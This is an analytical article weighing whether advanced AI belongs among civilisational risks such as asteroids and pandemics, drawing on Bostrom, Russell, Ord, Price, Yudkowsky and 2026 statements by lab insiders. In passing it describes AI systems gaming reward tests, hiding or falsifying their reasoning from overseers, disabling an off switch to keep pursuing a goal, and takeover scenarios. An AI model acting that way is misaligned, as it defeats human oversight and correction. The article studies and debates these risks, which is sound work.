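# Whether Artificial Intelligence Belongs Among Civilisational Risks Alongside Asteroids and Pandemics

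## What counts as a civilisational risk, and how AI came to be listed

A civilisational risk is a threat that could end human civilisation or cause it a lasting setback. Lists of such threats have long included asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war. Many now also include advanced AI, meaning artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. People disagree about whether it belongs there, and some of the disagreement is over definitions. The people who compile the lists do not all define "catastrophe" the same way, and people who give odds on an AI disaster often have different disasters in mind.

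### Catastrophic risk and existential risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines the two main categories in US law. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Every existential risk in this sense is also a global catastrophic risk, since extinction would set civilisation back. But not every global catastrophic risk is existential, because a disaster could kill a large part of humanity and still leave enough people and knowledge for a recovery.

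Philosophers often use "existential" more widely, following Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied it to any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if they die or suffer irreversible damage. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

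A conventional world war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom classes it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. Permanent disempowerment is the clearest example of the reverse, an existential outcome that need not be a catastrophe in the usual sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats it as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. Humanity would permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people went on living in comfort. This is existential in Bostrom's sense, even with no mass death. Under the Act it is not existential, because the species survives, and the wording leaves it unclear whether it would count as "setting back" civilisation.

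Bostrom also tied risk to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, recounts how Robert Oppenheimer halted the project to check Edward Teller's calculations. The assessors concluded that Teller was wrong but still recommended further work. Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk, although the outcome was physically impossible, because people must decide on the knowledge they have. On this reading, a threat with no track record is still a risk if informed people cannot exclude it. Some of those who object to listing AI reject this reasoning.

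### The usual threats

Natural hazards arise without human action. A large asteroid would do most of its damage after the impact, when dust in the upper atmosphere cooled the climate and cut food supplies. A supervolcano, which throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, would darken the sky in much the same way. A naturally emerging pathogen could kill an extreme number of people if it combined traits that already exist separately, such as the lethality of rabies, the contagiousness of the common cold and the long incubation of HIV.

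Engineered threats are those people create, deliberately or by accident. Nuclear war could burn cities, lift soot into the stratosphere and cause mass starvation as harvests failed. A laboratory-made pathogen could cause a pandemic as a natural one can, but someone may have chosen its properties. Such pathogens can also arise by accident. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Extreme climate change, an unintended by-product of industry, could lead to global conflict through famine and mass migration. In the scenario that most worries those who list AI as a risk, an advanced system could pursue some aim of its own at humanity's expense and resist correction.

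The border between the two groups is not always clear. The Global Challenges Foundation placed only asteroids and supervolcanoes in its "exogenic" class, for events whose basic probability humans cannot control. It grouped pandemics with nuclear war and climate change, as current risks that economic and technological development has made worse. An outbreak may begin in nature, but air travel and crowded cities spread it.

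### How AI joined the list

The worry goes back at least to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing called this a new danger but did not describe how a machine would get so far ahead.

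The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, supplied a mechanism. Once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to design a better machine, which can then do the same. Good thought this "explosion" might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. In a better-known 1965 paper, he called the machine that would start this process "ultraintelligent", meaning that it far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

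For decades this remained speculation, and serious people treated it that way. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two later writers on the subject, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden et al. call that scepticism perfectly reasonable, because no formal framework or observations supported the ideas at the time.

Bostrom's 2002 paper moved the idea from essays about the future into a catalogue of dangers. It lists "bangs", meaning sudden extinctions, in rough order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Natural disease comes ninth and asteroid or comet impact tenth. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction. He describes the AI failure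 as a mistake about goals, in which the makers ask a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom presented the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim, and it rests on one philosopher's judgement. The simulation entry alone would put many readers off. But the list set AI beside asteroids and disease under one definition, and later lists did the same.

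In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, closed in April 2024. The institute worked on the 2015 list with the Global Challenges Foundation, set up by a Swedish financial analyst. The list has twelve entries: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, pandemics, global system collapse, asteroids, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences and bad global governance. Each could have an "infinite impact", meaning that either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and does not recover. The compilers thought that none of the twelve was likely to lead directly to such an outcome, yet they called extremely intelligent AI a unique risk because "extinction is more likely than lesser impacts". Both statements can be true if the second is conditional, so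 that an AI disaster may well never come but would probably be total if it did. The compilers reasoned that such an AI would gather resources under almost any motivation, and that one whose motivations left out the survival of humanity would build a world without humans. They added that such an AI, under control, could help against most of the other risks.

The reception was mixed. A writer in the New Statesman found "very little evidence – perhaps none, outside science fiction" for the fear, and pointed out that AI was not very good at anything yet. The second point was fair in 2015 but is now out of date, although an AI can be capable without being dangerous.

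The Global Challenges Foundation has since changed its list. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* still had a general chapter on AI beside asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* keeps asteroids, has no chapter on pandemics or supervolcanoes, and covers AI under the narrower heading of military decision-making. Such lists depend on their compilers' purposes as well as on the hazards, so AI's presence on one is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

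The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the best-known text in this history, a single sentence calling mitigation of "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the statement makes, since the statement ranks AI risk as a priority without giving a probability.

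The Center for AI Safety's statement does not mention asteroids. It names pandemics and nuclear war only as examples, so the omission can't mean much, but both examples suited the argument for preparing in time. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risks of nuclear war. Governments have also begun lists of their own. The 2022 Act refers only to "emerging technologies", but RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which followed from it, covers AI by name.

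### Misalignment, loss of control and "p(doom)"

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Bostrom's calculating device is an extreme case, in which the machine follows the literal request instead of doing what the person meant. Burden et al. define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity, so a system can be well aligned with a tyrant.

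Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. A misaligned system that its operators can still switch off is a fault to repair. The graver scenarios require both misalignment and loss of control. The phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning across languages. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of it for AI in Chinese literature and derives one from the ordinary word for control. The glossary distinguishes between a system that no longer operates by its rules or human wishes and people who have lost the ability to manage it.

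The term "p(doom)", short for probability of doom, causes more confusion than either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a person's subjective probability that AI will bring about an existential catastrophe, and notes that "doom" may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. There is no standard method for estimating it. People also use the term for different time spans, and the blog post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the meanings: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that, if superintelligence arrives, everyone dies soon afterwards.

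A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes two people who both think that humanity will very probably lose power to AI and that AI will probably not kill everyone. One counts disempowerment as doom and reports 90%, while the other counts only extinction, reports 5%, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. They expect the same future but disagree about whether it is acceptable, and this isn't clear from the two figures.

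Published collections of such figures have the same weakness. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces them as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but it quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving a 10% to 25% chance of things going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". His estimate includes harm that people, organisations and states do with AI as well as failures of the model itself.

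### What it means to belong on the list

The claim that AI belongs beside asteroids and pandemics can mean that an AI catastrophe is as likely as the others, that it would be as bad, or that it deserves as much public preparation.

A risk does not have to be likely to be listed. Asteroids are included even though the chance of a civilisation-ending impact in any one lifetime is very small, and the U.S. Code requires the official assessments to include a comprehensive list of potential threats, even those "that may have very low likelihood". Severity alone is not enough, however. The Global Challenges Foundation left out nearby gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of intense radiation from space, because nobody could do anything useful about them.

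The 2023 statement is about preparation, which depends partly on the other two senses but also on whether action would help. Bostrom treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, when people can significantly raise or lower its probability. So a person may think an AI catastrophe is less likely than a severe pandemic and still want governments to prepare for it. Another may think it both likely and terrible, but doubt that anyone yet knows what preparation would work.

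People hold three positions on whether AI belongs among civilisational risks. The first is that AI is one of the gravest threats. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares misaligned AI with solar flares, supervolcanoes and high-mortality pandemics, and ranks AI highest. The second is that AI does not belong beside proven hazards. One reason sceptics give, recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025), is that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known. The third is that AI matters mainly because it makes existing threats worse, for instance by helping someone build a pathogen or by speeding up decisions in a nuclear crisis.

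## The case for ranking AI among the gravest risks

No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so people who rank AI among the gravest risks have to argue from premises rather than from past cases, which epidemiologists can use for pandemics. Anyone who rejects their conclusion should be able to say which premise is wrong, and critics do not all choose the same one.

### The argument in five premises

Most versions come to roughly this:

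1. People dominate other species because of their intelligence, not their strength.
2. Companies are building AI systems that may become more capable than people.
3. Nobody can yet reliably set the aims of such a system.
4. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist correction.
5. If it resisted successfully, the harm could be total and permanent.

If all five hold, advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, at least in Bostrom's wide sense.

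Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the prospect of AI putting humans in the same position "the gorilla problem". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. *Book Review* (2020), an essay on Russell's book, lists this among several objections for which Russell shows little respect. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have gained little from it. By the same logic, a machine would need to surpass people only in the abilities that bring power, such as planning, science and persuasion.

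When Russell wrote, the claim that machines would overtake people was mostly extrapolation, but there is now much more evidence for it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Even these do not yet surpass people in virtually every field, and proving theorems is a different skill from outmanoeuvring people. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

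The way companies train AI systems makes their aims hard to set. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a test scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A model that passes the test by cheating earns the same reward as one that does the job, and more capable models find more ways to cheat. Developers used to catch much of this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

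An AI system could resist correction without malice or a wish to live. In Russell's example, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. Almost any aim would give a system the same reason, as well as a reason to acquire money, computing power and allies. This argument assumes that AI systems have aims in the relevant sense, which some critics deny.

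This argument differs from most warnings about technology in claiming that the harm would be permanent. Survivors of a pandemic or an asteroid strike could rebuild unopposed, but after an AI takeover the system would still be there, with the same reason to prevent a recovery as it had to prevent correction. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." The premise of permanence leaves the physical means of a takeover largely unexplained, and many sceptics challenge the argument on that point.

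The argument requires every premise to be true, so the chance that it holds is found by multiplying the probabilities of its premises. Suppose a reader accepts that humans are dominant because of their intelligence, and gives each of the other four premises a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it. The chance that all of them hold is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. For a reader who gives each of the four a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. Moderate disagreement about the premises therefore produces enormous disagreement about the conclusion, which helps explain why informed people can read the same argument and judge the risk so differently.

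### Ord, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Three well-known books defend this argument, and each would change it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), would broaden the first and last premises. He attributes human dominance to cooperation as well as to individual minds, since people pool what they know and build on the work of earlier generations. If that is right, many copies of an AI system that share what they learn might matter more than a single brilliant machine. Like Bostrom, Ord uses "existential" in a broad sense, so the harm could be total even if people survived. He calls AI the most speculative of the major risks he covers, but thinks that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids.

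Russell would revise the premises about setting aims and resisting correction. He blames the habit of designing machines to pursue a fixed objective that people give them. Like King Midas, those people would get exactly what they asked for, even if it wasn't what they wanted. Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. He uses a small calculation to show that such a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

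A robot can book a hotel for its owner but is uncertain how much she would like the plan. It estimates that the value to her is between −40 and +60, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once gives an average result of +10, and switching itself off gives 0. If the robot instead proposes the plan and lets her switch it off, she does so in the 40% of cases where the value is negative, for a result of 0. She lets it go ahead in the other 60%, for an average of +30. The overall average is +18, the best of the three options. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the plan, the expected value of deferring is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[*U*] and 0.

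The robot gains from deferring only while it is unsure whether the plan is good. If it is certain, the owner's veto adds nothing, and if it thinks she often misjudges her own interests, the veto may seem harmful. So Russell accepts that a machine with a fixed objective would resist correction, but denies that every capable machine must have one. With his amendment, the problem looks solvable in principle, but this is less reassuring about present systems because the leading companies have not built their models this way.

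In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would, not just could, kill everyone. They say that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that training a system to behave a certain way does not give it the matching aim. They note that evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans went on to invent contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They also think people would get only one attempt, because a method that worked on weaker systems might fail on the first one strong enough to defeat humanity. They therefore call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

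In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calls the book better than expected and useful for organising one's thoughts, but declines to argue for any particular level of risk. That seems the right response to the book's confidence. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs five premises, a person must be about 99% sure of each, and the premises about aims and resistance are far less well established than that. However, the case for listing AI requires only that the conclusion could be true.

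### How AI differs from an asteroid

People who rank AI among the gravest risks argue that it is dangerous in ways an asteroid cannot be, though they accept that asteroids are a proven hazard and AI is not.

Unlike an asteroid, which does not plan or adapt, a capable AI system might learn about the defences against it. A method that deflects an asteroid in a test should work again when it is needed, but passing a safety test today may be weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave later. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working.

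Companies that compete with one another build AI, whereas nobody builds asteroids and no company would lose customers by deflecting one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people inside the laboratories see the hazards clearly and continue because they think a rival would move faster if they stopped. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but expects to lose if it slows down alone.

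But AI also differs from an asteroid in that people can decline to build it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, said in November that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Christiano did not say who supports or opposes one.

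The risk of an asteroid impact depends on orbits and barely changes from year to year. People who fear AI expect its yearly risk to rise as the systems improve, until someone solves alignment or developers stop building them. To take invented numbers, a steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about 5% over five years, while a risk that starts at 1% and doubles every year adds up to about 28%. After a first year without a catastrophe, the two would look identical. Nobody has yet measured the real trend for AI, and because safety methods also improve, the yearly risk might peak and fall. But if the risk is rising at all, years without a catastrophe are much less reassuring about AI than about asteroids.

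### Price's principle

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was replying to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm.

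Institutions routinely apply this principle. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for possible heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, letting some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

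The expected deaths from an extinction threat are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million threat comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand threat to eight million. Most people would struggle to feel the difference between two such unlikely threats, but the second is a thousand times worse. Someone can therefore be right that an AI catastrophe will probably never happen, even if the risk amounts to eight million expected deaths. Gowers applies the same calculation to reducing the risk. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

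Price uses two familiar cases to look for an acceptable level of risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation is much safer. Price assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which works out to roughly one accident per ten million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

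The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and it isn't obvious whether the AI equivalent of a flight would be a new model, a year of development, or the whole project of building superintelligence. Taking the proportions literally creates a worse problem. NASA's target allowed a one-in-100,000 chance of losing seven people. To keep the same expected loss with eight billion people at stake, the odds would have to be below about one in 110 trillion. Nobody can estimate odds that small, and no new technology could be shown to meet them.

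The principle is a good reason to investigate a threat but a poor rule for deciding what to permit. Price mostly uses it as a reason to investigate. He argues that people who want to set the AI concern aside, even experts, carry the heavier burden of proof because a wrong dismissal would do much more harm than a false alarm. That argument is persuasive when a false alarm costs only some research money, but less persuasive when the proposal is to halt a technology that might cure diseases, because a false alarm would then also lead to deaths.

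### The comparison with Pascal's wager

In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticised theorists who want to plan for very unlikely disasters "as though they were inevitable" because the consequences would be so great. He called the argument silly, saying it "can be used to justify just about anything".

Etzioni compared it to Blaise Pascal's argument for acting as if the Christian God exists. Pascal reasoned that unbelief risks infinite punishment, so even a small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet. Etzioni responded by imagining an anti-Christian God who punishes every Christian act with everlasting hell. Such a God is also very improbable, but Pascal's reasoning supports avoiding Christian acts just as well as it supports performing them.

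The problem comes from treating the loss as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, so the probability makes no difference and every such story has an equal claim on our attention. With a finite loss, the probability matters. If the odds of an AI catastrophe fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected loss falls from eight million lives to 8,000. At some point the odds are too low for the threat to be worth addressing, even by Price's very low threshold.

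*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, compares preparing for AI to everyday precautions. People wear seat belts although a crash on any one day is very unlikely, and they insure houses that will probably never burn down. By this reasoning, if preparing for AI is a Pascal's wager, so is buying insurance. But the reply compares the chance of a car crash with the chance that human-level AI arrives soon, when it should use the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Insurers also have long records of fires and crashes, and nobody has such a record for AI.

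Etzioni's objection defeats arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but the people who warn about AI do not think the probability is tiny. Ord puts the risk over a century at about one in ten. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a rebuttal in MIT Technology Review of an earlier article by Etzioni, cites Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The survey is old, and it does not measure the probability of catastrophe, because "on balance bad" includes much milder outcomes. It does show that concern about AI was not limited to people who multiply an infinite loss by a tiny probability.

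Some supporters are still open to the objection. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 list used the phrase "infinite impact", which is the language Etzioni attacks. Very large finite stakes cause nearly the same problem. If one counts 10 million billion future people who might never live, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them amounts to 10,000 expected lives lost, and almost any scenario could be given odds of one in a trillion. The argument is safer when it counts only people now alive and depends on odds of about one in a thousand or more.

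Etzioni's anti-Christian God also has a serious counterpart here. Failing to build advanced AI might itself leave humanity exposed, for example to a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. Neither this nor an AI catastrophe is absurdly unlikely, so anyone who takes the arithmetic seriously has to weigh the two risks against each other, and can't conclude from the high stakes alone that stopping AI development is the cautious choice.

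### Who holds the view in 2026

For years the people who argued this way were mostly philosophers and independent writers. In 2026 many of them build the systems.

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He criticised the companies' safety work as too weak for the competitive pressure it operates under, not as fake, and said that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable models, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

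Price conceded in 2023 that AI differed from the Challenger case, because the engineers who warned about the shuttle had designed the part that failed, while AI experts were talking about machines that did not yet exist. That difference is now smaller, since people at AI companies work with models that outsiders have never seen. But the shuttle engineers predicted that particular seals would fail in cold weather, and Hubinger and Marks gave no comparable mechanism. VandeHei and Allen think it reckless to ignore such warnings, but they also call them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

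Hinton puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity within a few decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He had already conceded much of Huang's point in August, when he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The bus comparison still holds if the figure is a guess, unless the guess is wrong by a factor of thousands.

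The most alarming estimates come from Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. On a podcast a week later, he put it at about 10% over the next year, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

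Christiano's figures and Hubinger's measure different things. An AI takeover need not kill everyone, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. *Driverless* reported this in its subtitle as "AI will probably kill most of us", but the most likely single cause can still have a probability well below half.

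The warnings come from more than a few named people. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests.

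The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how representative they are. A model can also be too dangerous to release for reasons well short of extinction, such as its skill at hacking. The article still supports the two premises about capability and control, because these employees describe systems that are improving quickly and that their makers struggle to contain in tests.

### The charge of marketing

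A company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also saying the product is extremely powerful, so it is fair to ask whether the warnings are advertising. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the largest firms. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised made a similar charge, but held that talk of an all-powerful AI weakens the case for regulating the industry. These accounts cannot both be right about the same warnings, and a motive used to explain both a call for regulation and its opposite explains little.

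The charge also fits some speakers better than others. Coxon quit his job and left the industry, and he wrote that executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. When Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His statement, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), would make poor advertising.

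Anthropic's stock market filing is weak evidence either way. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News gives the length of the warnings in the title of its report, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Such warnings are unlikely to attract investors, but companies have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, because an investor who has read the warning will find it harder to sue.

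People on every side of this dispute have motives that can be questioned. Huang, who dismisses Hinton's figures, sells the chips the industry runs on. In such cases, Price recommends ignoring attacks on people's motives unless they bear on how credible the advice is, and then looking at the advice itself.

Selection bias is a better reason for doubt than marketing. People who already feared AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and Hubinger and Marks both lead safety work at the same company, where they presumably hear many of the same arguments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. This explanation fits Coxon less well, since his job was to make models more capable, and it hardly fits Gowers at all. Until recently Gowers worried more about climate change, and he avoided reading about AI risk partly because he feared it would give him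 moral responsibilities he did not want. When he did read about it, he came to take the danger seriously but remained unsure how large it is.

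## The case against placing AI beside asteroids and pandemics

Sceptics about AI risk reject different claims. Some deny that anything like present AI could cause a catastrophe. Others accept a small chance of one but object to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. This second group can agree that AI belongs on a list of civilisational risks and still think governments should spend their time on something else. The sceptics' main arguments concern precedent, the speed at which technology spreads, the scarcity of public attention and the limits of current methods, and a person can accept one of these without accepting the rest.

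### No precedent and no agreed hazard

Asteroids and pandemics have struck before, and scientists know how they kill. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI, and the people who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about what would cause the deaths.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, supports this point with a formula from risk analysis, *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*. Risk is the probability of a hazard (*H*) multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it (*E*) and by how vulnerable that is (*V*). For an asteroid, the hazard is a rock of a certain size on a certain path, the exposure is everyone who depends on harvests, and the vulnerability depends partly on how much food is stored. For AI, the exposure is clear, but Benthall finds the hazard and the vulnerability vague. The term "AI" is too imprecise to identify a hazard. Benthall takes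 a narrower candidate from the computer scientist Cal Newport, a language-model agent that works unsupervised for long periods with dangerous tools, but this still doesn't specify how long the periods are or how dangerous the tools are.

Most stories of extinction by AI also involve something else, such as an engineered virus or nuclear weapons, which Benthall says is the direct hazard. Whether anyone could build a virus that kills everybody is a question for other sciences, and AI researchers have not answered it. If it is possible, someone would presumably do it eventually without AI, so the sensible response is to strengthen public health everywhere. Benthall treats machines dominating people of their own accord as a separate problem. Social scientists could study how past attempts at domination fared, and how easily people could sabotage a hostile system's supply of power and components.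 Benthall favours regulating AI and does not deny that many people could die, but disputes whether "AI" is the right name for the danger and whether AI researchers are the right people to measure it.

Much of this is fair, but the older entries on the list would struggle to pass the same test. An asteroid would kill most of its victims through cold and hunger, so by Benthall's reasoning the direct hazard is famine. People list the asteroid because stopping it could prevent the famine. "Pandemic" is also a loose term, since it covers pathogens that nobody has yet identified.

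Not every risk on the list has a precedent. No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out nuclear war, yet hardly anyone would leave it off. For asteroids and pandemics, scientists can extrapolate from older or smaller events using mechanisms they understand. For AI, they have far fewer such events and understand the mechanisms much less well. This makes the risk harder to estimate, and some critics conclude that any probability is too unreliable for policy, but the difficulty isn't evidence that the risk is small.

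*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues that intelligence does not decide whether one species drives another to extinction. People who rank AI among the gravest risks often point out that humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction, but the essay gives a counterexample. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering the climate or its habitat. The essay argues that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI systems with electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive, at least until machines ran every mine,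 power station and chip factory.

The Devonian example supports the other side at least as much. Plants caused a mass extinction without hostility and without outwitting anyone, so an AI system that lacked both malice and all-round brilliance could still be dangerous. The argument that AI depends on human labour is stronger, and it has held up since 2023, when Richards and colleagues said that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI software. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by next year, which is far short of running a mine. But a system that needs human labour has a reason to keep some people working and no obvious reason to leave them in charge. Losing control in this way would still be existential in Bostrom's wide sense of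 the word.

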